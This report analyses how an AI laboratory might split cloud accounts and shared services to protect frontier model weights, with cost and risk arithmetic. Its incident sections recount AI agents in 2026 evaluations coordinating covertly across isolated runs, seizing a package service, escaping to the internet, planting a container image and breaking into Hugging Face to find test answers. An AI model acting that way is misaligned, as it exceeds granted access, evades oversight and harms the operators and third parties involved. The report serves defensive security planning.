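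Suppose the invented laboratory gives each of its 40 active training runs its own account, and ten of those runs load the frontier model. A package mirror that serves all 40 accounts has the frontier model's 100 points in its blast radius. If the laboratory splits the same work among 80 accounts but keeps the one mirror, the mirror's blast radius still includes those 100 points.

### The floor under the number of readers

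Shared services also add to the chance of losing the frontier weights. Suppose that one shared service can read them and that an intruder has a 2% chance of taking it over in a year, independently of any theft from a researcher. With *n* readers and the same 1% chance for each, the chance of losing the weights becomes

1 − 0.98 × 0.99^*n*.

| Split | Readers | Readers alone | With one shared service |
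|---|---|---|---|
| One open account | 200 | 87% | 87% |
| Model account used by several teams | 40 | 33% | 34% |
| Team account used by one team | 20 | 18% | 20% |
| Run account | 15 | 14% | 16% |
| Weights account | 5 | 5% | 7% |
| Weights that nobody can read directly | 0 | 0% | 2% |

The total risk of theft never falls below 2%, however finely the laboratory splits its accounts. The service accounts for more than a quarter of the risk when there are five readers, but it hardly matters when there are 200, because a thief will probably get the weights through one of the readers anyway.

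One such service adds about as much risk as two more readers, and a training system may depend on several. If ten services can each reach the weights, a laboratory with five readers has a 22% chance of losing them, which is higher than the chance for a laboratory with 20 readers and no shared services.

The 2% is a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on who can contact the service. A mirror that accepts requests from untested code, or from AI agents with hacking skills, is much more exposed than one that serves a few reviewed jobs. If the chance of compromise is 20%, the total for five readers rises to 24%.

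### Taipale and Lainio's model

Taipale and Lainio, whose definition of blast radius we have been using, offer a more general way to measure this risk. They group services into trust domains, in which all services get their credentials from one source, called the root, such as a signing key. An intruder who controls the root can issue credentials for every service in the domain. If the intruder controls one service instead, they can act as any other service whose credentials that service can create.

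One cloud account can contain several trust domains, and services in different accounts can rely on the same trust root.

To the score described earlier, which adds up chance times blast radius, they add a separate term for issuers whose credentials services in several domains accept. In simplified notation, the total is

Σ *p(x)* × BR(*x*) + Σ *p(a)* × *A(a)*.

The first sum is over every service and root, *x*, and the second is over every such issuer, *a*. *A(a)* is the value of all the services, in any domain, that accept credentials from *a*, plus the value of whatever an intruder can reach from those services.

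Taipale and Lainio illustrate the second term with a login service in one domain and services for payments and orders in another. If those two services accept credentials from the login service, an intruder who controls the login service can reach them both. The boundary between the domains doesn't change, so a diagram that shows only the boundaries would miss the danger.

The same arithmetic shows when a second copy of a service is worth having. Suppose the invented laboratory has one access broker for its research account, worth 70 points, and its weights account, worth 100. With a 2% yearly chance of compromise, the broker contributes

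0.02 × 170 = 3.4 points a year.

If the laboratory gives the weights account its own broker with the same 2% chance, the total is

0.02 × 70 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.4 points a year.

The second broker does not change the expected loss. Taipale and Lainio make the same point about roots, which add the same amount of risk to every design if they are all equally likely to be compromised. Splitting the broker stops one break-in from exposing all eight models, but it does not make the frontier model safer.

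The second broker has to be harder to attack than the first. It should be, because only five people and a few programs need to contact it, and it needs few of the features that a broker for 200 researchers does. If its chance of compromise is 0.5%, the total falls to 1.9 points.

### Up to 36% less expected impact

Taipale and Lainio tested their method on the pattern of calls in Train-Ticket, a public test application with 32 services. They tried designs with one to six domains under two limits on the delay that crossing between domains could add. Compared with a single domain, the designs that took risk into account reduced mean expected impact by 30.7% and 36.2%, while designs chosen mainly to minimize delay reduced it by 12%. On a slower simulated network, the results of the risk-aware method overlapped with those from grouping services that often call each other.

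A laboratory shouldn't expect the same 36% from splitting its cloud accounts. The test used synthetic probabilities and values. It penalized each boundary only for the delay it added, in milliseconds, and assumed that an extra domain cost nothing to run. It also set the chance of a compromised root to zero, so the 36% comes from containing compromised services and doesn't account for a compromised broker or signing key.

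The test also doesn't show how many domains are enough. In an earlier comparison, the search returned six domains under both risk scenarios, but six was the maximum allowed.

They also tested, in 230 small synthetic cases, whether it was better to draw the boundaries first and then decide which services could create credentials for others, or to decide both together. Drawing the boundaries first gave a worse score in 195 cases. On average, the score was about 30% worse when services passed credentials along a chain, but less than 3% worse when the hierarchy had only two levels. This suggests that a laboratory should decide which services will cross its account boundaries while it is drawing them, and avoid long chains of services that can each act as the next.

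### One package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and neither company's account describes a theft of frontier weights. The incident is still a useful test of these ideas because the agents got as far as they did largely through things that otherwise separate systems shared.

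According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own containers, which are isolated spaces for running programs. The containers weren't supposed to contact public software sites. Instead, they got packages from an internal service, a self-hosted copy of the commercial product Artifactory. Many research jobs used the same credential for that service.

In May, agents in separate runs began leaving notes for each other on the package service. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit a flaw. Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack alongside METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated. This setup resembles giving each training run its own account while all the accounts share one package mirror.

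In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call said the evaluation could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI then found signs of the takeover.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the parts it knew were vulnerable. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the public internet through the rebuilt service, and they soon exploited another previously unknown flaw in it.

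Giving each job its own credential limits what an intruder can do with a stolen one and makes it easier to trace requests to a particular job. But it doesn't protect against a flaw in the service itself, so it is not enough if many jobs still depend on the same instance of that service.

On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it. The agent got out through the package service instead, which had internet access.

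On the same day, agents also replaced a trusted container image in the service's cache with one of their own. An image is the packaged software from which a container starts, so any job that later requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it.

On July 19, agents went further into OpenAI's systems. Starting from the package service, they took over the machine it ran on and became administrators of a cluster, a group of machines managed together. They obtained access tokens for the systems that stored OpenAI's secrets, managed cloud identities and built software for the research environment. They used the tokens to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover this later break-in, so these details come only from OpenAI.

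An account for each run probably wouldn't have stopped any of this, because the package service would still have served every account. Putting the service itself in an account with no permissions elsewhere might have helped more. Agents could still have used it to reach the internet or distribute altered software, but taking over its machines should not have given them access to the systems that managed secrets and identities. OpenAI describes clusters and services rather than cloud accounts, so it is hard to say how much this would have helped.

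### One connector credential at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had divided its systems into several clusters. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) explains that an intruder started on a single worker that processed datasets. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27 with a detailed timeline. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent also reached the internal network and the systems that hold source code. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

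A shared credential appears to have let the agent move between clusters. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that an internal connector used the same credential in several clusters, with full administrator rights. The agent found it in a store of 136 keys, along with a key to the company's private network. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's admission that it had "wrongly provisioned" its access broker, so that one stolen credential gave administrator rights "everywhere". Delinea sells access-control tools, but the quoted words are Hugging Face's.

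A narrower credential exposed much less in the same attack. OpenAI describes another agent that took over a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine it ran on. These let the agent read information about that machine and its own workload, but the cluster denied its attempts to list other systems or read the cluster's stored secrets.

So a laboratory may gain more from limiting the credentials inside its clusters than from adding clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that exposed service credentials made most of the damage possible once the agents could run code. It recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the identities that programs use. The credentials have to expire in much less than a day, though. Some of the tokens in this attack lasted 24 hours, according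 to trackr.live, and OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The private-network key also weakens network restrictions, which would otherwise help against stolen credentials. Hugging Face's code repositories accepted requests only through its own network, but the agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to that network. A laboratory that allows access to its weights only from its own network has to protect the network's keys as carefully as the weights.

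### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the agents' reach differently. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face said the agent had full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reported administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged workload in another. Its detailed account describes the access to the first cluster as read-only and used to take an inventory.

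Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* points out that both companies reconstructed the attack from the traces it left in logs. Their accounts may differ partly because Hugging Face described what the credential allowed, while OpenAI described what its agents had demonstrably done with it.

When a laboratory decides how to separate its systems, what the credential allowed matters more than what the agents did with it. The agents used it to list about 54 destinations, and a different intruder might have gone on to use more of them. Measuring blast radius by what one intruder touched would underestimate it.

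### What the companies separated afterwards

Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and put stricter controls on what its clusters would run. In its July 16 disclosure, the company didn't mention giving each cluster its own connector credential, which would be the most direct repair. But it was still investigating at that point, and the full timeline came out 11 days later.

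OpenAI made more extensive changes to the systems around its models. It first blocked research containers from using the package service, then removed the service from that environment. It also moved the checkpoints of the model family involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. These storage changes come close to creating a weights account after the fact, although OpenAI's main concern was what the model might do.

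Its technical report adds several details to the tighter controls described earlier:

- Risky or untrusted model code must run in a virtual machine, which separates it more strongly from the computer underneath.
- Two independent layers of network controls restrict that code, one around the virtual machine and one around the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that the code can still contact.
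- Compromised jobs and services should be unable to change their own network boundaries.

OpenAI also bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet through another service. This closes the gap its earlier rules left, provided the company has found all the indirect routes. It is using its own models to look for weaknesses in these protections, but it hasn't published results showing how well they work.

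### Which services to share

A laboratory can test each service by assuming that an intruder controls it completely, then listing the files the service could read, the credentials it could issue, the jobs it could change and the code it could supply. If any of these would give access to the frontier weights, the weights account should have its own instance of the service, and nothing in the research account should be able to control that instance.

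Giving each account its own credential for a shared service is enough when the service has no power over the accounts and the main worry is a thief who steals the credential from one account. For example, if each account uses its own credential to send measurements to a monitoring system, a thief who steals one can't pose as the other accounts. But if the monitoring system can log in to machines and run commands, separate credentials won't help much against an intruder who controls the system, since it holds all of them.

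For the invented laboratory, the test gives these results:

| Service | What an intruder who controls it could do | Arrangement for the weights account |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker or secrets store | Enter any account that accepts its credentials | Separate instance |
| Job scheduler or software-delivery system | Start or change a job that loads the weights | Separate instance |
| Package mirror or image store | Supply altered code to a job that loads the weights | Separate instance containing only approved software |
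| Internet proxy | Open a way out for stolen files | No connection |
| Backup system | Read whatever it copies | Separate instance for checkpoints |
| Monitoring that can't run commands or read files | See or falsify measurements | Shared instance, separate credentials |
| Log store that only receives records | Read or delete the records | Shared instance, separate credentials, no secrets in the logs |
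| Cost reports | See what the laboratory spends | Shared |

Even with its own instance, the package mirror will download whatever an intruder has put on the research mirror if it copies new software from there automatically. Staff should approve each package and record its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The weights account can then reject any file that doesn't match. Jobs should also be unable to write to the mirror, since OpenAI's agents used their mirror to pass information between runs that were supposed to be separate.

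Most of the other accounts can share all of these services. If 30 small experiments produce models that nobody would steal, giving each one its own scheduler and package mirror would protect very little, and the duplicates would cost money and take up staff time. Giving each run its own credential for the shared mirror still makes sense, as does keeping the mirror in an account with few permissions. A shared access broker for research shouldn't be able to issue credentials for production or the weights account.

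The staff sign-on system is the hardest service to separate. On Google Cloud and Azure, anyone who controls the organization or tenant may be able to create a new reader in every account below it. A laboratory could put its weights in a second organization or tenant with its own sign-on system, but the five readers would then need a second set of identities. Requiring approval from a separate system before anyone can read the weights would take less work and give partial protection, provided the sign-on system's administrators can't approve the request themselves.

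The laboratory also has to replace the old keys for anything it separates. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluation runs regained administrator access to the package service with key material that earlier agents had left in the service's cache. If a new access broker for the weights account started with a copy of the research broker's signing key, an intruder who had stolen that key from research could still enter the weights account.

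## Quotas, GPU capacity and cost

Running separate services for the weights account costs money, but a laboratory's largest cloud expense is usually its GPUs. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory rents 10,000 GPUs and divides them among its accounts. If one account can't use the GPUs another leaves idle, the laboratory pays for unused capacity. All three providers now offer ways to share reserved machines between accounts, so a laboratory can often keep permissions separate while its accounts draw on the same GPUs.

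### Permission to start GPUs and GPUs held in reserve

AWS usually sets quotas for each account in each region (a group of data centers in the same area). Keeping experiments and production in separate accounts therefore prevents a runaway experiment from using up the quota that production needs. Each account also has its own limits on how often programs may send requests to AWS, which matters when a job starts hundreds of machines at once.

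Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* describes two limits on processor cores for each Azure subscription in each region, one on the total and one on each family of machines. Azure refuses a deployment that exceeds either. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, both limits start at 350 cores for a customer with an Enterprise Agreement, and pay-as-you-go customers start with 20 cores per region. If an eight-GPU machine has 96 cores, 350 cores are enough for three machines, or 24 GPUs. A laboratory that opened a subscription for each team would need a quota increase for nearly every subscription.

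A quota permits a customer to start machines but doesn't guarantee that the provider has any available. A reservation sets machines aside for the customer, who pays for them even when they are unused.

Suppose the laboratory gives each team an account with 1,000 GPUs. For 30 days, one team uses only 400, while another could use 1,600. If the 1,000 is a quota, the second team has to wait for an increase, but the laboratory pays nothing for the 600 GPUs that the first team didn't start. If the 1,000 is a reservation, the laboratory pays for 432,000 unused GPU-hours (600 GPUs × 720 hours), or $864,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

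Stranded quota is fairly easy to fix. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* lets a customer pool its approved quota across several subscriptions and move the unused part without asking Microsoft again. Microsoft also offers an API for sharing compute quota between subscriptions. On AWS, all use of a shared ordinary (On-Demand) Capacity Reservation counts against the owning account's quota, according to AWS's *Shared Capacity Reservations*. The laboratory can therefore request one large quota for the owning account and keep the others small. Small quotas also limit the bill a thief can run up, although a thief in an account with access to a shared reservation can also start the reserved machines.

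### Which reservations accounts can share

| Reservation | Who can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AWS On-Demand Capacity Reservation | Accounts inside or outside the organization | Sharing excludes dedicated machines |
| AWS Capacity Block | Accounts in the same organization | Sharing excludes UltraServers; 256 machines across the organization on any date |
| Google Cloud shared reservation | Up to 100 projects in the same organization | The organization must first allow a project to create one |
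| Azure capacity reservation group | Other subscriptions, including all those in a management group | Sharing entered public preview in October 2025 |

AWS charges nothing extra for sharing an On-Demand Capacity Reservation. By default, the owner pays for unused capacity and each account pays for the machines it runs. The owner can instead assign the bill for unused capacity to a particular account, which gives a team a reason to release GPUs it doesn't need.

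A Capacity Block is a booking of GPU machines for a fixed period. Customers can book one to 64 machines for up to six months, as much as eight weeks ahead (AWS 2026). In the same announcement, AWS extended these bookings to GovCloud, the restricted network that RAND prefers for sensitive weights. According to AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks*, the owner pays the whole price upfront, and other accounts pay only operating-system charges for the machines they run.

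AWS gives the example of a data science team that reserves GPUs for two weeks and finishes in four days, while a computer vision team waits another week to start. If the reservation covered 64 machines with eight GPUs each, about 123,000 GPU-hours would go unused over the remaining ten days. With sharing turned on, the second team could start as soon as the first finished.

The laboratory couldn't run entirely on Capacity Blocks. According to *Capacity Blocks for ML*, AWS limits an organization to 256 machines on any date, which is 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine, about a fifth of what the laboratory rents. Opening more accounts doesn't raise the limit, because it covers the whole organization. AWS also doesn't let customers cancel a Capacity Block. But machines in a Capacity Block don't count against On-Demand quotas, so a new account with a tiny quota can still use them.

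A single Google Cloud reservation can serve up to 100 projects, according to the company's *Best practices for shared reservations*. That is enough for all 40 of the laboratory's live runs. By default, projects can't create or change shared reservations, so an administrator has to permit it, according to Google Cloud's *Manage shared reservation creation*. Customers can also share capacity they have booked for a future date.

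Azure added this option later. Tarannum91 (2025), writing for Microsoft, announced that customers could share a capacity reservation group with other subscriptions. Previously, only the subscription that held the group could use it. Microsoft's *Share a Capacity Reservation Group (Preview)*, from its documentation for Azure in China, recommends one main subscription to hold the groups for each application or workload. Azure bills each machine to the subscription that runs it. A laboratory should check that the feature covers its type of GPU before planning around it.

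Several of these options are recent, so keeping all the GPUs in one account is less advisable now than it was two years ago. For example, sharing for Capacity Blocks became generally available in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026).

### What sharing does to the boundary

On AWS, accounts can share a reservation without getting access to each other's machines. The owner can see which accounts are using a Capacity Block and how many machines each is running, but can't modify those machines. The other accounts can see only how much capacity the reservation has and how much is free. So a research account and a weights account could draw on the same reservation without permission to read each other's files.

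An intruder or a careless researcher in one small experiment's account could still delay a frontier run that shares its reservation. Capacity Blocks are first come, first served, even for the owner. If a research account starts its machines first, they keep the capacity until someone in that account stops them or until 30 minutes before the booking ends. If the owner stops sharing the reservation, the account can't start new machines in it, but those already running continue. The laboratory needs a scheduler that controls who may start machines, or a separate reservation for the frontier run.

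The strictest weights account may not be able to share GPU capacity with other accounts. At RAND's level 3, machines that store weights must not serve the cloud provider's other customers. On AWS, the obvious way to meet that requirement is dedicated tenancy, which keeps a customer's machines on hardware that other customers don't use. But AWS lets accounts share On-Demand Capacity Reservations only for machines with ordinary tenancy, and Capacity Blocks don't support dedicated tenancy. UltraServers, which connect several machines at very high speed and suit the largest models, can't be shared either.

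AWS doesn't offer reservation sharing to new accounts or those with a limited billing history. It lists this rule among the conditions for sharing a reservation, so the rule probably applies to the account that owns the reservation, not the accounts that receive capacity from it. A laboratory that plans to open three run accounts a week should still confirm that new accounts can receive shared capacity before it commits to the plan.

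### One training job across several accounts

Sharing GPUs between jobs is simpler than running one job across accounts. The GPUs in a large training job exchange results at every step, so their machines have to be close together and connected by a very fast network.

AWS allows at least part of this. A cluster placement group keeps machines close together, and AWS's *Shared placement groups* says that several accounts can start machines in the same group. They can connect their private networks directly to get the full benefit of the short distance. Since August 2025, accounts have also been able to share reservations inside these groups, according to AWS's *New Sharing and Targeting Capabilities for EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2025). Capacity Blocks don't support placement groups, but AWS automatically places their machines close together.

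Placing machines close together doesn't guarantee that a training job will run at full speed across accounts. AWS's instructions for shared placement groups don't mention EFA, its network connection for this kind of training, so a laboratory would have to test its own job.

There is little reason to split a training job across accounts. In a large job, each machine usually holds part of the model and constantly exchanges data with the others. An intruder who controls the job's code in one account could probably collect the rest of the weights from the other accounts. The laboratory would then have two accounts to protect, and a breach of either could expose the model. On any of the three clouds, it is sensible to keep each training job inside one account and share GPUs only between jobs.

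### Limits on the number of accounts

AWS allows ten accounts in an organization by default, sometimes fewer for a new customer, and will raise the limit to as many as 50,000 for customers that qualify. The three-account laboratory and the four-account version with a weights account both fit within the default. The laboratories with 24 model accounts or 30 team accounts need an increase.

Giving each run its own account requires a limit of about 81 accounts, before any for security or logging. That covers 40 live accounts, about 39 closed accounts that still count toward the limit while awaiting deletion, and the laboratory's evaluation and production accounts. A limit of that size is still a small request. AWS (2026) now lets customers look up their limit and how much of it they have used, which they previously had to ask AWS about.

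AWS Control Tower, a service for setting up accounts, can run five account operations at once by default and ten at most, according to AWS's *Request a quota increase*. Opening the first 40 accounts would take eight rounds at the default limit. After that, opening about three accounts and closing about three each week is well within the limit.

Google Cloud can evidently support tens of thousands of projects, since Terra moved more than 33,000 workspaces into their own projects. A laboratory using Google Cloud is likely to run into the limit of 100 projects per shared reservation first. On Azure, the laboratory should confirm how many subscriptions its contract allows, but the small starting quota in each subscription is probably the bigger nuisance.

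### Three costs compared

Cloud prices vary by region and contract, and large customers negotiate discounts. The prices below are assumed round numbers, so it matters how large an error in them would change the comparison.

Every account has some fixed costs. If network gateways cost $70 a month, private connections to the provider's services $70, logging $60 and threat detection $100, the total is $300 a month per account.

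| Split | Live accounts | Fixed cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Per environment | 3 | $10,800 |
| Weights account added | 4 | $14,400 |
| Per model | 24 | $86,400 |
| Per team | 30 | $108,000 |
| Per run | 40 | $144,000 |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between splits. Providers usually charge for logging and threat detection by the amount of activity, so monitoring the same work costs about the same in 40 accounts as in three. Several accounts can also use one network gateway, although that creates another shared service. An isolated weights account may not need an internet gateway.

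Storage costs even less. A checkpoint with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, twice the size of the model in the earlier copying examples. At an assumed $25 per TB a month, one extra copy costs $50 a month, or $600 a year. If each of the ten runs that start from the frontier model kept its own copy, the total would be $6,000 a year.

A checkpoint that can restart a training run also contains the training software's working data, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. But each run would save those files whether or not it had its own account. The risk of theft is a much better reason to avoid extra copies than the cost of storing them.

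Idle GPUs are in a different class. If partitioning leaves 5% of the 10,000 GPUs unused throughout the year, the waste is

500 × 8,760 = 4.38 million GPU-hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the idle GPUs cost $8.76 million, about 61 times the fixed cost of 40 accounts. Eight GPUs idle all year would cost about as much as all 40 accounts. The price of a GPU-hour would have to fall to about three cents for the two costs to be equal. Even if each account cost ten times as much as assumed, the 40 accounts would cost $1.44 million, a sixth of the cost of the idle GPUs.

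### Is 5% realistic?

Published measurements come from clusters partitioned in different ways, and none directly tests cloud accounts. They cover both the allocation rate, which is the share of GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to jobs, and utilization, which is how much the GPUs actually compute. Partitioning does harm mainly by leaving GPUs unassigned while other people wait.

In the most direct comparison, *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 jobs on 16 GPUs, first with a fixed quota for each group and then with a scheduler that let groups borrow idle GPUs and reclaimed them when the owner needed them. Borrowing cut the time to finish all the jobs by 24%, from 4,430 seconds to 3,369, and the average wait by 37%. This suggests that fixed partitions can waste far more than 5%. However, one badly placed job makes a large difference on 16 GPUs, and a laboratory with 10,000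 GPUs has many more ways to fit its jobs together.

The same team studied a university cluster of 219 GPUs in 12 partitions, each with a fixed monthly quota. Average utilization over a week was 19.8%. Groups submitted jobs in bursts, used up their quotas, and then left their allocations idle until the next burst. Short jobs, most of which ran for less than half an hour, had a median wait of 47 minutes.

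A much larger cluster gives a figure closer to the assumption. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *GFS* that, in a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs at Alibaba, one organization's demand varied between 74 and 86 GPUs and another's between 67 and 90. Separate partitions would need 176 GPUs to cover both peaks. A shared pool would need at least 164, because the first organization uses at least 74 even when the second peaks at 90. Pooling would therefore save at most 12 GPUs, or about 7%, and nothing if the peaks coincided.

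Duan and colleagues then deployed a scheduler that predicts each organization's demand and adjusts how many GPUs low-priority jobs may borrow. Allocation rates rose by as much as 22.8%, depending on the type of GPU, and the team valued the gain at about $460,000 a month, or $5.5 million a year. This is the same order of magnitude as the $8.76 million above, for a cluster of similar size. But they compared January 2024 with October 2024, and other things may have changed in between. The scheduler also improved things other than quotas, so a laboratory that only stopped partitioning would get just part of the gain.

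The split between research and production could be especially wasteful, because a model service needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a four-hour test on an eight-GPU machine. When the machine ran only an online service, on four of the GPUs, its GPUs spent 1.0% of the time computing. When other work ran on the GPUs during quiet periods, the figure rose to 51.5%. The service in this test was almost always idle, so a busy product would leave much less spare capacity.

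### Idle GPUs in a shared pool

Pooling all GPUs doesn't guarantee that they do useful work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports GPU utilization of 29% over ten days on a cluster where requests for more than one GPU waited a median of two days. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analyzed about 40 million records from Alibaba and found that 52.7% of the jobs assigned to a machine never became ready to run. They also summarize another study of Alibaba's clusters, which found plenty of idle GPUs, but these were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors, were in the wrong part of the network or were reserved.

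A large training run can leave much of a shared pool idle before it starts. In a simulation in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), the scheduler had to clear more than 1,200 machines for one job, and the share of machines in use fell from 90% to below 50% while the scheduler waited. That loss would occur whether or not the frontier run had its own account.

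Reservations can even increase GPU utilization. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a scientific cluster of more than 1,400 GPUs that introduced reservations for its A100s, a popular type of GPU. Average utilization rose from 21.5% to 31.4%, perhaps because people who book a GPU for a fixed period are more careful to use it.

Good scheduling seems to matter at least as much as the number of partitions. *Kant* (2025) describes an inference cluster of about a hundred GPUs in which tenants drew their quotas from shared pools of machines, and the scheduler kept about 93% of the GPUs allocated. This was easier because demand was just below capacity. Zhang and Liao report that Runway, an AI video company, raised its GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points with a program that decides when each job may start.

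### GPUs for the weights account

Partitioning would leave 500 GPUs idle, at a cost of $8.76 million a year. If shared reservations let the laboratory use four-fifths of them, 100 would remain idle and the cost would fall to about $1.75 million a year. One year's saving, about $7 million, would pay the fixed costs of 40 accounts for nearly 50 years. The four-fifths is a guess, but using even a tenth of the idle GPUs would save $876,000 a year.

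To get this saving, the laboratory should hold most of its reservations in one account that contains no models and share them with the other accounts. That account's administrators can decide which accounts may use the GPUs but cannot access what runs on them. One scheduler would also have to track demand from every account, which makes it a powerful shared service. It should be able to grant GPUs to the weights account but not start or change jobs there.

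The frontier cluster is harder to fit into this arrangement. Suppose it has 6,000 of the 10,000 GPUs and runs on dedicated machines that the laboratory can't share. The laboratory can still keep them busy by queuing other work that needs the frontier model, such as evaluations and fine-tuning runs, behind the main training run. That work belongs inside the boundary anyway. If 2% of the cluster's GPUs were still idle, the cost would be 120 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 per GPU-hour, or about $2.1 million a year.

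## Operational work and researcher friction

A finer split also takes up people's time, which is harder to price than idle GPUs. The platform team has to set up, update and close every account, and researchers have to ask for files they could open themselves if everything were in one account.

### Setting up an account

| What a new account needs | What a program can do | What a person still decides |
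|---|---|---|
| Owner | Record the name and send reminders | Who is responsible, and who takes over if that person leaves |
| Network | Build it from a template | Whether it may connect to other accounts or the internet |
| Roles | Create the standard ones | Who gets which role |
| Guardrail policies | Apply the rules for a group of accounts | Which group the account belongs in |
| Logs | Send them to a central account | How long to keep them |
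| Alerts | Switch on the standard ones | Who responds, and which alerts to ignore |
| Closing date | Warn the owner and freeze the account | Which checkpoints to keep |

AWS warns that giving each workload its own account takes "good investment" in automation. It lists network set-up, limits on roles, guardrail policies and quotas among the things to automate.

Trust links need the most judgment. A program can reject a link that admits a whole account instead of one role, or one with no end date. It can also detect when a new link from research to evaluation would complete a path to the weights, because evaluation already has a link to the weights account. But someone has to decide whether the evaluators need the frontier model or could run the same test on an older one.

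Suppose that at the invented laboratory, setting up an account by hand and later closing it takes 16 hours of staff time. Automation would reduce this to two hours of decisions per account, but would take 400 hours a year to build and maintain.

| Accounts created in a year | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 hours | 406 hours |
| 30 | 480 hours | 460 hours |
| 160 | 2,560 hours | 720 hours |

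At 1,800 working hours a year, creating 160 accounts annually would take 1.4 full-time staff by hand and 0.4 with automation. On these assumptions, automation saves time if a laboratory creates more than about 29 accounts a year. A laboratory with three environment accounts creates them only once, and one with 30 team accounts does most of the work in its first year. Only a laboratory with a separate account for each run would create 160 every year.

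ProGlove, which gives each customer a separate account, reportedly has three people running about 6,000 accounts. That is encouraging, but its accounts are probably close copies. Training runs differ more, because each needs its own starting checkpoint, data and group of people.

### Policy drift

After set-up, accounts can slowly stop matching the rules the laboratory meant to apply to them, which engineers call drift. Suppose the platform team sends a monthly update to every live account, perhaps to add an alert or narrow a role, and the update has an independent 1% chance of failing in each account. With *n* accounts, the chance that an update fails in at least one is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

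| Live accounts | Chance of a gap after one update | Gaps expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 30 | 26% | 3.6 |
| 40 | 33% | 4.8 |
| 160 | 80% | 19.2 |

The laboratory that uses a separate account for each run has 40 live accounts, so the last row would apply only if it left a whole year's accounts open.

If each gap lasts until the next monthly update, the 40 accounts have about 144 account-days a year with a rule missing. A program that compares every account with the intended settings once a day and fixes any differences would cut this to about five.

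It also matters which accounts have the gaps. If ten of the 40 accounts hold the frontier model, the laboratory can expect 1.2 gaps a year in those ten. With a single weights account, it can expect 0.12 a year in that account, or about one every eight years.

Setting a guardrail policy above the accounts avoids some of these failures, because one change applies to every account below. But a mistake in that change also affects every account at once, so the platform team should test it on a few unimportant accounts first.

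Engineers also cause drift, for example by widening a role's permissions by hand to rescue a failing run and forgetting to narrow them again. A program that automatically restores the standard permissions may stop the run, so engineers need a way to record a temporary exception.

OpenAI uses AI models to search for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI said it also planned to have researchers from the security company Cathedral use its models to test its defenses.

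A laboratory should periodically trigger its alarms and automatic stops on purpose, because checking their settings doesn't show whether they work. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that contacted an outside chatbot during training on September 20. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

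### One policy for many accounts

People who do the same job usually need the same permissions in every account they use. According to Yi (2024), *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy*, an undergraduate thesis at Seoul National University, an administrator has to write the same policy in each account, and developers have to log in again with a second proof of identity each time they switch accounts.

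AWS's single sign-on service deals with both problems. A developer signs in once and chooses an account from a list. An administrator defines a "permission set", a reusable collection of policies, and assigns it to a person or group for a particular account. In Yi's example, a company writes one permission set for front-end developers and uses it in the accounts of several products.

Suppose the invented laboratory has 30 team accounts and four kinds of staff job. Permission sets would let it maintain four definitions instead of 120 separate policies, and changing one kind of job would take one edit instead of 30. The laboratory would still have to decide who gets each permission set in which account, and programs such as training jobs would need their own roles.

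Permission sets also make mistakes easier to repeat. If the researchers' set lets them read every bucket, they can do so in every account where an administrator assigns it. The weights account should have its own permission sets, which only a few people can edit.

Yi thinks it is impractical to limit everyone to exactly the actions they need, because administrators would get a flood of requests for temporary access. He recommends starting with full access to each service that a team uses, then using the records to remove access nobody needs. This is reasonable for most research tools but dangerous for storage, since full access to storage would include every unprotected bucket. For valuable weights, the laboratory should start with no access and add permissions.

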